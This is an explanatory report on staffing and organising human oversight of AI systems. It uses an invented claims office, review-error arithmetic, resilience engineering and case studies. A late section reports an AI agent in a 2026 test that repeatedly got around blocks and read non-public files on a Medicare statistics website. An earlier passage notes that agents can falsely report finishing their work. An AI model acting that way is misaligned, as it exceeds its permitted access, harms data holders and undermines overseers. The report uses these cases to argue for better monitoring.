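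Managers may resist the last row of the table most, because it makes them answer for errors that used to be recorded under other people's names. Suppose the head of claims cuts the review time to 5 minutes per draft. This frees 1,680 minutes a day, but handlers then catch 50% of wrong drafts instead of 70%, so about 12 wrong decisions a day get past them instead of 7. The head of claims should explain the 5 additional errors, because the handlers are working as instructed.

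## Organising and staffing oversight

Whoever sets the number of drafts per day also limits what each overseer can see. In the invented claims office, each of the 12 handlers reviews 50 of the 600 daily drafts. Suppose that after an update, the AI system starts misreading the dates on one repair firm's invoices and drafts 6 more wrong refusals a day. Each handler would get about one of these every two days. A handler who spots the error will correct it without knowing that colleagues are correcting the same thing. Someone who counts corrections by repair firm could see the pattern within a week, but too late to stop the first letters. Neither of them has much reason to ask whether the insurer is still using the system within its contract. One person at one screen, however careful, can't do all three jobs of correcting drafts, finding patterns across handlers and checking that the system is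 used as the contract allows.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people follow the work as it happens and can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people review many outputs over days or weeks and change the AI system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. The table shows the layers for the AI tool that checks head scans.

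| Layer | Who oversees | What they see | How often | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists who report on the scans | The tool's flags and confidence scores, next to the image and the patient's history | Continuously, during clinical work | One report: they can override the tool, look again, get a second opinion or alert the clinical team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, changes after an update | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or update | The tool, its alerts, local protocols and training. They can also restrict or suspend its use |
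| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims, reports from the other two layers | At periodic audits, and after a serious incident | Permission to use the tool: they can demand retraining, or restrict or withdraw approval |

A radiologist who corrects one missed bleed can't tell whether the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients, because that only becomes visible across many scans. The systemic layer can miss problems too, because logs may be incomplete, averages can hide clinically important errors, and a team may come to accept a recurring fault as normal.

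The layers are roles, so one person can work in several. A radiologist may use the tool, override it for one patient and report a pattern of errors to the safety team. People who meet a risk they can't reduce should report it to a layer that can, and people in higher layers also have to warn those below. In an example from air traffic control, controllers and their supervisors report incidents to the design and safety teams. A changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers get it. In the meantime, they can override the existing system or switch it off.

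The longer a concern takes to reach the insurer's systemic overseers, the more errors can get through. If they meet once a week, the update could produce 30 wrong refusals before they discuss it, and about 9 would get past the handlers. With monthly meetings, those figures could rise to about 126 and 38. The office therefore also needs a trigger for extra meetings, such as a rule that the overseers meet the next morning if corrections of one kind double within a day.

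Having several layers of oversight also creates a new way to fail. In the hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. It first transcribes the answers, and it makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, especially if English isn't the applicant's first language. A good applicant may get a low score as a result. The hiring manager can ignore the score and has a tool that warns of transcription errors. A technician monitors the figures for whole groups of applicants and can stop the system. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a fairness problem.

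When Gaube and colleagues wrote these roles down, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two designated overseers. For example, the manager might think the technician would have stopped the system if accents were a serious problem, while the technician might expect managers to ignore any score from a bad recording. The written procedure makes this more likely because it leaves decisions to each overseer's discretion and doesn't specify how many transcription errors make a score unusable. Appointing another overseer would probably make matters worse. It would be better to set a limit on transcription errors and name one person who has to act when a recording exceeds it.

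Gaube and colleagues found this gap by filling in a template on paper. They haven't measured whether organisations with three layers prevent more harm than those with one. But the exercise takes little effort, and a gap that is visible on paper is unlikely to close by itself in practice.

### Keeping the organisation in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in decisions that an AI system makes or prepares. Herrmann argues that such a person can use their judgement only if their organisation supports it. He and Pfeiffer call this "keeping the organisation in the loop". They developed the idea from two companies that used predictive maintenance, in which software analyses sensor data to warn that a machine may soon fail.

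At the first company, a German car manufacturer, the warnings went to plant operators. Many were false alarms, but operators had to inspect the plant each time. They began to collect warnings and deal with the most urgent ones first. They also had to negotiate repair times, consult specialists and record what they had done. If an operator overrode a warning, the service team needed to understand why. Deciding whether to accept or reject an alarm therefore involved several people, and managers had to give them time for it.

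At the second company, a pump manufacturer, service technicians and data analysts worked out together why the AI system had flagged an unusual reading. If they found a real problem, they first protected the customer's pump, then added a rule to a simpler program that could display the reason for its alarms. This turned an AI output that was hard to explain into a check that any technician could follow. The data analysts also met the system's developers every week.

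Herrmann derives a set of tasks for managers from these cases. Managers have to decide who may change an AI output and under what conditions, allow enough time to check it, and support employees who disagree with the system. They have to tell others affected by a change, and watch for new laws or contracts that alter what the system may do. They also have to notice when people keep making the same correction, because that means the system needs changing. In the claims office, the appeals team, the other handlers and the person who deals with the supplier would need to know when a handler corrects a date.

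This takes a good deal of effort, and Herrmann doesn't recommend it everywhere. A reliable tool that one person uses for a separate task may need little more than training. The effort grows when the technology is unfinished, when the work is unusual or when several people depend on the result. His evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. The study of the car manufacturer relies on company documents and four interviews, and many of the arrangements he describes are options that people discussed but whose results nobody has measured.

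### A dedicated team or the people who do the work

The AI Act doesn't settle who should oversee a system. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that overseers can be the employees who use the system or third parties.

People at the car manufacturer disagreed about this. One option was a supervisor who would approve each step from warning to repair for a whole series of robot-operated workstations. The plant operators objected that such a person would lack the experience of looking after a plant every day. Herrmann adds that the work could be monotonous and lead to too much trust in the system. Managers also considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the warnings, because they feared that operators would change the thresholds to save themselves maintenance work. But interviewees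 worried that key users would be overburdened, would not know the equipment well enough, and might decide out of mistrust.

The operators themselves proposed letting the people who run the machines make provisional changes immediately. A team of experienced operators, foremen and specialists would then check each change against past cases and decide whether to keep it. This uses far more of the available knowledge, but colleagues may also settle things informally, so nobody can later find out why a threshold changed.

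The claims office has a similar choice between handlers and a specialist team. Handlers know about the repair firm with the round sums and can phone a roofer, but they have a daily target and see only their own drafts. A specialist team has time to look for patterns and can stop the system without missing a target. After two years away from claims, though, its members may no longer recognise an odd estimate, and handlers may come to regard errors as the team's problem.

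A combination of front-line and dedicated oversight is probably best. Handlers would correct single drafts and could provisionally send one kind of claim back to people. A small group would review these restrictions the next day, study the week's corrections and check a sample of accepted claims. If each handler spends one day in ten in this group, the group uses 468 minutes a day, a tenth of the office's time, and its members still handle claims on the other nine days. Someone has to stay in the group permanently, or nobody will remember why last month's members made a restriction. None of these sources compares how many errors dedicated and front-line overseers catch, so the insurer would have to treat the combination as a trial.

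### Institutions that expect overseers to err

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes fail. They may lack competence, or they may have the wrong incentives because they are bored, short of time or keen to please a client. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who influence a decision before it takes effect (such as a handler reviewing a draft), from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards (such as an appeals officer or an auditor).

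His remedy comes from the theory of democracy. Citizens can place some trust in a government partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers assume that office-holders may abuse their position. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this idea:

- Justification: an organisation gives reasons for using the system, and evidence that its overseers can do their job.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that none of them depends on being hired again by the same developer.
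- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which makes one person's bad motives or biases matter less.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body can extend its powers unchecked, because others with similar expertise can challenge it.
- Justiciability and accountability: people affected by a decision can appeal or go to court.
- Transparency: outsiders can find out whether a person is really involved, how the oversight works and how well the overseers perform.

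The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every year is harder to capture but has less time to learn how the system fails. Laux expects each principle to improve incentives wherever it applies, but is less sure how some of them affect competence. He wrote mainly for public institutions, argues from theory and doesn't test the principles together. A small insurer can't set up rival oversight bodies, but it could assign a different person every six months to check accepted claims and let an outsider see the results.

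Laux also gives a reason to be careful with second-degree overseers. He cites experiments by Logg and colleagues in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and when they had expertise in forecasting. An untrained reviewer deciding between a handler and the AI system may therefore be more inclined than the handler to side with the system. If so, a second check could reverse some of the handler's corrections.

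### What a second reviewer adds

The obvious way to make a decision collective is to add a second reviewer. If two handlers review every draft, each catches 70% of the wrong ones and they err independently, the second will catch 70% of the 30% that the first missed:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.91

If the two handlers erred independently, about 2 of the 24 wrong drafts a day would reach customers instead of 7. But they probably won't err independently. They see the same summary with the same misread date, and the second may relax because a colleague has already approved the draft. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, the two together catch 79% (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30), and about 5 wrong drafts get through. The office has then doubled its reviewing time to stop about 2 more errors a day.

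Handlers also wrongly change 5% of the 576 sound drafts, so the way disagreements between two reviewers are resolved matters. In the next table, all reviewers are assumed to err independently, and the numbers are rounded.

| Arrangement | Wrong drafts missed | Sound drafts wrongly changed | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| One reviewer | 7 | 29 | 36 |
| Two reviewers, either can change a draft | 2 | 56 | 58 |
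| Two reviewers, both must agree to a change | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The arrangement that catches 91% of wrong drafts also produces the largest number of wrong decisions, because each reviewer adds mistakes. This result depends on the 5% figure, which is invented, but an insurer still shouldn't add a reviewer without measuring how often reviewers spoil sound drafts.

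The table also illustrates Laux's point about the AI Act. The 2023 drafts of the Act required at least two people to confirm the results of remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Laux suggests that this rule may be meant to guard against bad incentives. He argues that if the aim was better judgement, there should be a third person, because combining only two judgements almost never improves accuracy. He also warns that groups can amplify their members' errors, especially if they discuss a case before each member has formed an opinion.

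Three full reviews of every draft would take far too much time, but the office can get the benefit of agreement between reviewers in much less. A single reviewer wants to change about 46 drafts a day, 17 of them rightly and 29 wrongly. Only these drafts need a second review, which at 7.5 minutes each takes 345 minutes, or about 7% of the office's time. The second reviewer should see the original documents but not the first reviewer's reasons, and should also get a few approved drafts, so that they can't assume something is wrong. If, even with these precautions, they confirm all the right changes and half of the wrong ones, the office will make about 22 wrong decisions a day, which is barely better than no review.

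### Workload and waiting times

A plan like this works only if people have time for it. Reviewing 600 drafts at 6 minutes each takes 3,600 of the handlers' 4,680 minutes a day, or 77%. At 9 minutes each, it takes 5,400 minutes, or 115%. The handlers would then either leave 80 drafts a day unreviewed or, more likely, speed up without telling anyone, in which case the records would still show 600 reviews.

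Other work could take up most of the remaining 23% in the first case. Suppose the office also spends 90 minutes a day on claims whose two dates differ, 345 minutes on second opinions, and an extra 216 minutes on the 36 claims that handlers decide with the draft hidden, which take 12 minutes each instead of 6. The total rises to 4,251 minutes, or 91% of the time available. If one handler is ill, it is 99%. If two are ill, it is 109%, and the office has reached what resilience researchers call saturation. This calculation doesn't include meetings, training, a storm or the small group that studies patterns.

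Averages over a whole day also hide how long a particular case waits. Suppose one experienced handler works as a specialist and receives all the cases that others escalate, at 7.5 minutes each. The specialist could deal with 52 cases in a full day. The simplest queueing model gives the average wait before the specialist starts on a case:

average wait = time per case × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

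With 40 cases a day, the specialist is busy 77% of the time and a case waits 25 minutes on average. With 48 cases, a fifth more, the specialist is busy 92% of the time and the average wait is 90 minutes, more than three times as long. If the specialist handled only the 46 second opinions, the wait would be almost an hour. At 52 cases a day, the queue would keep growing.

The model assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, at the same average rate all day. The time per case is assumed to follow an exponential distribution, which means it varies widely around its average. The model also assumes that one specialist takes cases in order of arrival and that nobody withdraws a case. Unfinished cases wait until the next working day, but the night does not count towards the wait. The results are averages over a long period. If every case took exactly 7.5 minutes, the waits would be half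 as long. In practice, cases are likely to come in bursts, for instance after a faulty update, which makes waits longer.

Handlers who expect a 90-minute wait may stop escalating cases and decide by themselves. This is a greater danger than the delay itself, which does little harm to a letter that leaves at five o'clock. A second specialist sharing the queue would reduce the average wait at 48 cases from 90 minutes to about 2. Each specialist would be busy less than half the time and could review ordinary drafts between cases. The second post would probably be the first to go in an efficiency drive, because on paper one person can do the work.

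### How many agents one person can supervise

AI agents don't need constant attention, so one person may be able to supervise several. Robotics researchers developed a formula for this number, which they call "fan-out":

fan-out = time an agent can be left alone ÷ time it then needs from a person + 1

Suppose the insurer has agents that collect missing documents. Each can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes from a handler. While one agent works alone, the handler can attend to five others, so the fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6.

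This is an upper limit, and a sensible workload would be lower. The formula assumes that no two agents need help at once. If both times vary at random, as in the queueing model, the agents sometimes need help together, and each waits almost 6 minutes on average for the handler. The formula also ignores the time it takes to switch between agents. If the handler needs 2 minutes to remember what an agent was doing, the time spent helping it rises to 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to about 4.

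The formula's most serious limitation for oversight is that it depends on what "can be left alone" means. A stuck robot usually stops moving, but a software agent may misunderstand a request, carry on and report that it has finished. If the insurer measures the time until an agent asks for help, an agent that never asks will seem to need almost no supervision, and the fan-out will be highest for the agents that most need watching. The insurer should instead estimate how long an agent can work before an undetected error becomes costly or irreversible. The 4 minutes must also include the time spent checking the finished work as well as answering the agent's questions.

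### When AI-written code outgrew its reviewers

Software companies have already faced this problem on a large scale. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. AI tools have made writing code much faster, but reviewers still need time to read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose managers wanted to double output with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company kept up mainly by letting more work skip human review, since the human reviewers didn't get faster. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, and received about 9% more comments from people.

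In the same study, pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier number. If that growth covers the same period as the review figures, every 100 earlier pull requests would have become 180. The number reviewed by people would have risen from 89 to about 122, an increase of more than a third, while the number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 58.

It is less clear whether this did harm. The number of pull requests that undid an earlier change rose by a factor of 1.4, more slowly than pull requests overall. In the two weeks after a change written with AI, its author was no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature. The study treats both results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable for faults that somebody notices quickly, but both measures miss slower ones, such as code that works today but that nobody on the team understands.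 The results are less reassuring for an insurer, because a wrong decision on a claim is usually harder to notice than faulty code.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a split between programmers who see human review as the bottleneck and those who want people to remain accountable at every step. StrongDM has instructed its AI agents that humans must not review code. Because that decision is explicit, its managers can defend or reverse it. A company does worse if it keeps a rule that people review everything but quietly lets a third of the work pass without human review.

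Reviewers also have to cope with poor submissions. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers said they had more pull requests to deal with, and 26% called low-effort, AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem, while 35% called them a minor one. These are opinions, not measured workloads. A plausible reason for them is that someone can now produce a submission in minutes and leave the effort of judging it to a reviewer. The claims office can avoid some of this by stopping the system from drafting a decision when a page is missing.

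The closest evidence on people who supervise several agents comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which analysed open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) without signs of AI, and this share hardly changed. The rate for those written with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors the analysis calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests they direct many agents.

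Agents can explain only part of that low rate, because the rate for fleet operators was already about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use. Operators may also have personally checked code that had no formal review. But an operator who runs as many agents as the fan-out formula allows has no time left for careful reading, and their colleagues receive several times as much code as before. An organisation that wants each person to run more agents should therefore add colleagues' reviewing time to its staffing plan, because the formula counts only the operator's time.

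## Preparing for failures and unexpected situations

A staffing plan that works on an ordinary day can fail when the AI system goes down, a storm doubles the number of claims, or an update produces a kind of error no handler has seen before. Most of the safeguards described so far deal with known errors. For example, the invented claims office compares two dates because an analyst discovered that the AI system confuses them. Resilience engineers assume that no list of known errors is complete, and ask what resources people will have when something else happens.

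An organisation needs both approaches, but they can conflict. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, cites work by Carlson and Doyle on systems that withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but are fragile to unplanned ones. In the claims office, handlers may stop checking dates because the automatic comparison does it for them. If an update then breaks the comparison without anyone noticing, nobody will be checking the dates.

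### Hollnagel's four abilities

Hollnagel (2010) divides resilience into four abilities. An organisation that lacks any one of them is not resilient, even if it excels at the others. The right-hand column below lists questions about each ability for a workplace that uses AI.

| Ability | What it means | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Deal with regular and irregular conditions effectively and flexibly | What can people do in the first hour after the AI system stops? Who may switch it off on a Friday evening? Can staff open the files without it? |
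| Monitor | Follow short-term developments and threats, and revise the view of what is risky | What would reveal that the drafts have got worse before a customer complains? Who notices that reviewers are running out of time? |
| Learn | Understand correctly what happened and why | What changed after the last serious error? Does anyone study the difficult days that ended well? |
| Anticipate | Consider long-term threats and opportunities | What if the supplier withdraws the model or doubles the price? Who will still be able to decide a case unaided in five years? |

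An office with an excellent dashboard can't stop an error from spreading if nobody there is allowed to stop the system. Organisations that use AI are probably still tempted to invest mainly in monitoring, because software produces plenty of figures to display. Woods's slightly different list includes the ability to "synchronize", meaning that people in different roles adjust to each other as events speed up. This is a useful addition because each team might score well on all four of Hollnagel's abilities and still get in the others' way.

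### Running out of capacity

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility assumes that resources are always limited and that change never stops. So every unit, whether a person, a team or a company, can handle only a certain range of events, and sooner or later something will happen outside that range. As demands grow, the unit approaches saturation. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past its limit. Graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, is the ability to stretch beyond the usual limit by finding new resources, ways of working and priorities. A hospital emergency department does this when it reorganises after an accident with many casualties.

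No unit has enough capacity for every event, so its survival depends on neighbouring units lending it some in time. On an ordinary day, the invented claims office needs 4,251 of its 4,680 handler minutes, including all the extra checks it has planned. If two handlers are ill, the other ten have 3,900 minutes, which is 351 too few. An appeals officer who can do a handler's work has 390 minutes a day, just enough to cover the shortfall if the officer starts in the morning. If the supervisor waits until the queue is obvious and asks two hours before the end of the day, the officer can add only 120 minutes, leaving 231 minutes of work undone.

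The supervisor therefore needs signs of overload that appear earlier than a long queue. Handlers who are running out of time will probably first skip work that nobody measures, such as phoning roofers or reading the original documents before giving a second opinion. A sudden drop in escalated cases may mean that people have stopped asking for help. None of these signs is certain, so it is better to treat them as a reason to ask the handlers what is happening than as proof of overload.

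Lending staff time also leaves the lending team with less for its own work. Woods points out that a unit judged only by its own results has good reason to keep its resources, and that helping depends on trust that the favour will be returned. Managers can make lending easier by agreeing beforehand that lent hours don't count against the appeals team's target. They should also look for neighbouring teams that are busy at different times. A storm fills the claims queue at once but the appeals queue only weeks later, so these teams can help each other. A second claims team in the same region would be overloaded on the same day.

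Woods describes three ways in which adaptation breaks down, and each could happen in the claims office:

- Decompensation: problems arrive faster than people can respond. Handlers are still correcting yesterday's faulty drafts when today's come in.
- Working at cross-purposes: each group does what is sensible for itself and makes things worse for another. Handlers clear their queue by refusing doubtful claims, which then flood the appeals team.
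- Getting stuck in outdated approaches: people keep using a method that no longer works. The office goes on checking dates carefully after an update that has fixed the dates and introduced errors in the valuations.

The evidence for the theory comes mainly from case studies. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) compares the theory with the failure of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. The train entered service in December 2012, after years of delay, and the operators withdrew it on 17 January 2013, after ice caused one train to lose a base plate. The operators had cancelled the existing service when they introduced the new one, so they had nothing to fall back on. As disruption increased, they found and carried out solutions more slowly than the situation required.

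Moerman and colleagues found most of the theory's patterns in the records of this case. That is fairly weak support, because they chose a project they knew had failed and then looked for matches. They were also generous in counting one statement about saturation as observed, since they noted that the behaviour was traditional risk management rather than saturation as the theory describes it. The case is more convincing as a warning about fallbacks. An insurer that abolishes its manual process on the day it launches an AI system repeats the railway operators' mistake.

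### How review time shrinks

Spare capacity tends to disappear even when nobody decides to remove it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave an influential explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which describes work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from the first boundary, and workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from the second. Together these pressures push work towards the third. Safety campaigns push the other way, but people feel the pressure of cost and effort every day.

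Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the number of passengers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns had each tried to save money or time. None of them could see, from their own department, how their choices weakened protections that others relied on. With those protections weakened, a single human act was enough to start the accident. Court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters convinced Rasmussen that such accidents come from a gradual migration of this kind, not from independent errors that happen to coincide.

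The time for reviewing AI drafts can shrink in the same way. In the table, the invented office cuts this time in three steps, and its handlers are assumed to catch fewer errors after each cut. The last column shows a day on which a faulty update raises the number of wrong drafts from 24 to 72.

| Minutes per draft | Minutes saved per day | Wrong drafts caught | Missed on an ordinary day | Missed on a bad day |
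|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | – | 70% | 7 | 22 |
| 7 | 480 | 66% | 8 | 24 |
| 6 | 1,080 | 60% | 10 | 29 |
| 5 | 1,680 | 50% | 12 | 36 |

Each step looks reasonable. The first saves more than a full day of one handler's work and lets through about one more error, which nobody would notice among the normal variation. The head of claims sees the saving immediately but sees the errors only weeks later, if at all. Handlers contribute too, because opening an invoice is tedious and almost always turns out to be unnecessary. After the third step, without anyone having decided it, the office misses as many errors on an ordinary day as it used to miss on quite a bad one.

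An extra safeguard may not stop the drift. Rasmussen often found that people adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it out. If the insurer adds a second automatic check, someone will probably use it to argue that 5 minutes are now enough. A more robust measure is to set a minimum review time while nobody is under pressure, and to require anyone who wants to lower it to present figures on missed errors first. The minimum has to cover the whole task, or managers will keep the review time the same and add other work to it.

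Rasmussen's account is plausible but hard to test. It rests largely on disasters, and there are no court reports on organisations that drifted for years and then corrected themselves, or drifted without harm. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift towards the boundary. Because the simulation is built from Rasmussen's own ideas, it shows that those ideas are consistent with each other, but not how common such drift is. An office can check whether it is drifting by comparing this year's review times with last year's.

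### Air France 447 and the abrupt handover

Even a well-rested and competent person can fail if a machine hands over control suddenly. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the French accident investigators, the BEA, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed, and the flight controls lost some of their automatic protections. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots in the cockpit suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while working out what had gone wrong.

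The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot mostly kept pulling. The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, yet the crew never understood that they had stalled. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

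The warnings added to the confusion. A stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot referred to it. It later stopped because the measured speed had dropped so low that the computer rejected the reading as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose for a short time, the reading became valid again and the alarm returned. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

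The pilots therefore had control before they understood what they were controlling. The plant operators Bainbridge described used to arrive up to half an hour early to build up that kind of understanding. The handover made a difficult situation harder, as did the lack of training and the misleading alarm. It doesn't fully explain the accident, because other crews had lost their speed readings in similar aircraft and flown on safely.

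Office staff usually have more than four minutes to respond, but an AI agent can put them in a similar position. Suppose the invented insurer's agent stops with an error message halfway through collecting documents for a claim. The handler has to find out what the agent was trying to do, what it has already sent to the customer, which of its findings are doubtful, and whether a deadline is about to pass. If the agent records these four things as it works, the handler can understand the situation without having to reconstruct it from a long log under pressure.

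Handing work over to people before a crisis also helps. If the share of claims with conflicting dates rises from 10% to 20% during a morning, the office can return the claims that depend on a date to its handlers and let the AI system continue with the rest. The handlers then have time to find out what is wrong, and they still have help with their other work. However, people will sometimes take over cases that the system would have dealt with correctly. If this happens too often, they will start to ignore the signal to take over, so the office has to adjust the threshold for handing over as it gains experience.

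### A day without the AI system

A complete outage is in some ways the easiest failure to manage, because everyone can see it. Suppose the invented insurer's AI system is unavailable for a whole working day. The earlier calculations assumed that an unaided decision takes 12 minutes. In an unplanned outage, handlers also have to look up policy terms and write the letters themselves, so 15 minutes is more realistic. The 12 handlers have 4,680 working minutes between them, so they settle 312 of the 600 claims and leave 288 waiting. If they are out of practice and need 20 minutes per claim, they settle 234 and leave 366.

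The next day the system is back and produces drafts for the backlog as well as for 600 new claims. How quickly the office recovers depends on its spare capacity. On the earlier figures, ordinary work leaves 429 minutes a day free. If each waiting claim takes 6 minutes to review, the office needs about four days to clear 288 of them and just over five to clear 366. An office that uses all its time on ordinary days never clears the backlog without overtime or outside help.

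A planned fallback mode can reduce the backlog. Suppose the 15-minute average comes from 400 simple claims that take 12.5 minutes each and 200 harder ones that take 20 minutes each. On such days, the insurer could let handlers pay small claims after a 5-minute check, but not refuse any.

| | Settled on the day | Waiting | Days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, in practice | 312 | 288 | 4.0 |
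| By hand, out of practice | 234 | 366 | 5.1 |
| Short check for small claims | up to 534 | 66 or more | 0.9 or more |

The short check would let some wrong payments through, so the insurer has to decide in advance whether to accept these or make more than 200 additional customers wait. It should also decide which claims come first. A family that has lost its roof needs an answer today, while somebody with a damaged fence can probably wait a week. If the insurer hasn't decided this before the outage, handlers will tend to start with the easy claims or the customers who call most often.

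The fallback has to work without the system that failed. If the customers' documents are stored in the AI supplier's system, handlers may not be able to open a single file during an outage, however skilled they are. To find problems like this in advance, two handlers could spend one morning a month working without the system. At 15 minutes each, they would settle 26 claims in 390 minutes, compared with 156 minutes for reviewing 26 drafts, so the drill would take less than four extra hours of staff time a month. It would also show whether a claim takes 15 minutes or 20 to settle without the system. Handlers already decide a few claims each day with the draft hidden, which maintains their judgement but doesn't test whether they can find the letter templates.

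Woods reports that companies running large internet services "embrace" small failures, even during important periods of operation, because these show which skills and tools people need. They examine each failure soon afterwards, without looking for someone to blame. An insurer shouldn't experiment with real refusals, but it could switch the AI system off for an hour on a quiet afternoon.

An outage forces people to slow down, but slowing the work takes more courage when the system is still running and the drafts merely look odd. Woods warns that people lose initiative when managers insist on working strictly to plan, especially if they threaten to punish adaptations that later prove mistaken. The insurer could let any supervisor halve the pace for two hours without asking, after which the head of claims must confirm or end the slowdown. Managers would then judge the decision by what the supervisor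 knew at the time, because supervisors who are punished for false alarms will wait until they are certain, which is usually too late.

### Eighty-three days before a warning

An AI incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long it can take for a warning to reach the people who need it. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got past the protections of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages.

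| Event | Date in 2026, Australian time | Time since the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the website | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 days |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 days |
| The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | Nine days after the email | 92 days |

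Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date it gives for the agent's access.

The longest delay came before OpenAI discovered the incident. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent had repeatedly run into blocks and gone around them, but OpenAI found this only when it looked back over billions of agent runs. People can't watch that many runs individually, so monitoring would have to automatically flag agents that keep trying after a refusal.

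The next delay was about four weeks, between discovery and notification. OpenAI attributes it to "validating and investigating the facts" in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. An organisation has some reason to check before it raises an alarm, but a short preliminary warning would have let the agency start protecting the website while OpenAI continued to investigate.

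OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day and which also received hoaxes. The minister responsible admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better. Checking it constantly would have saved about a day and a half, but 83 days had already passed before the email arrived. The news then took nine days to spread within the government, and this delay matters more because each agency could start responding only once it had heard.

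In terms of Hollnagel's abilities, monitoring was slow at OpenAI, and responding was slow at both organisations, partly because they had no direct line to each other. An insurer and its AI supplier can set up a direct line before they need it. Their contract could require the supplier to report a suspected fault within a day to a named person or that person's deputy, marking the report as preliminary if necessary. The two companies should also send a test message now and then, in case the named person has changed jobs.

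### Measuring resilience

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how resilient an organisation is until something goes wrong. A year without accidents may reflect good preparation or good luck. Reasoning about resilience can also become circular if people call an organisation resilient because it survived a crisis or brittle because it collapsed, and by then the label is too late to help.

Hollnagel proposes measuring the four abilities instead of the outcomes. The chapter *RAG*, in the book *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, introduces the Resilience Analysis Grid (later renamed the Resilience Assessment Grid) for this. An organisation writes a set of questions for each ability, people who know the work rate the answers, and a chart shows where the organisation is strong or weak. In the claims office, one question under "respond" might be how confident handlers are that they could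 work for a day without AI. The grid is meant more for finding where the organisation should improve, and checking whether it has, than for ranking it against others.

Researchers have used the grid in workplaces. *Using the resilience assessment grid* describes an adaptation for hospitals, needed because the original questions were too general and abstract to use directly. *Measuring Resilience Potentials* (2020) reports a pilot programme and treats the results as measures of a potential, on the view that an organisation cannot simply "be" resilient. Hollnagel (2020) reproduces six items on monitoring from Sekeľová and Lališ's application of the grid, such as whether the organisation maintains its database and follows up on implementation.

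These applications partly answer the objection by showing that people can turn four broad abilities into questions about their own work. But the answers are still opinions, and staff who have never worked through an outage may be confident for no good reason. It is easy to rate whether a database is maintained, but an organisation can have a well-maintained database that nobody acts on. Because each organisation rewrites the questions, scores also can't be compared directly between organisations.

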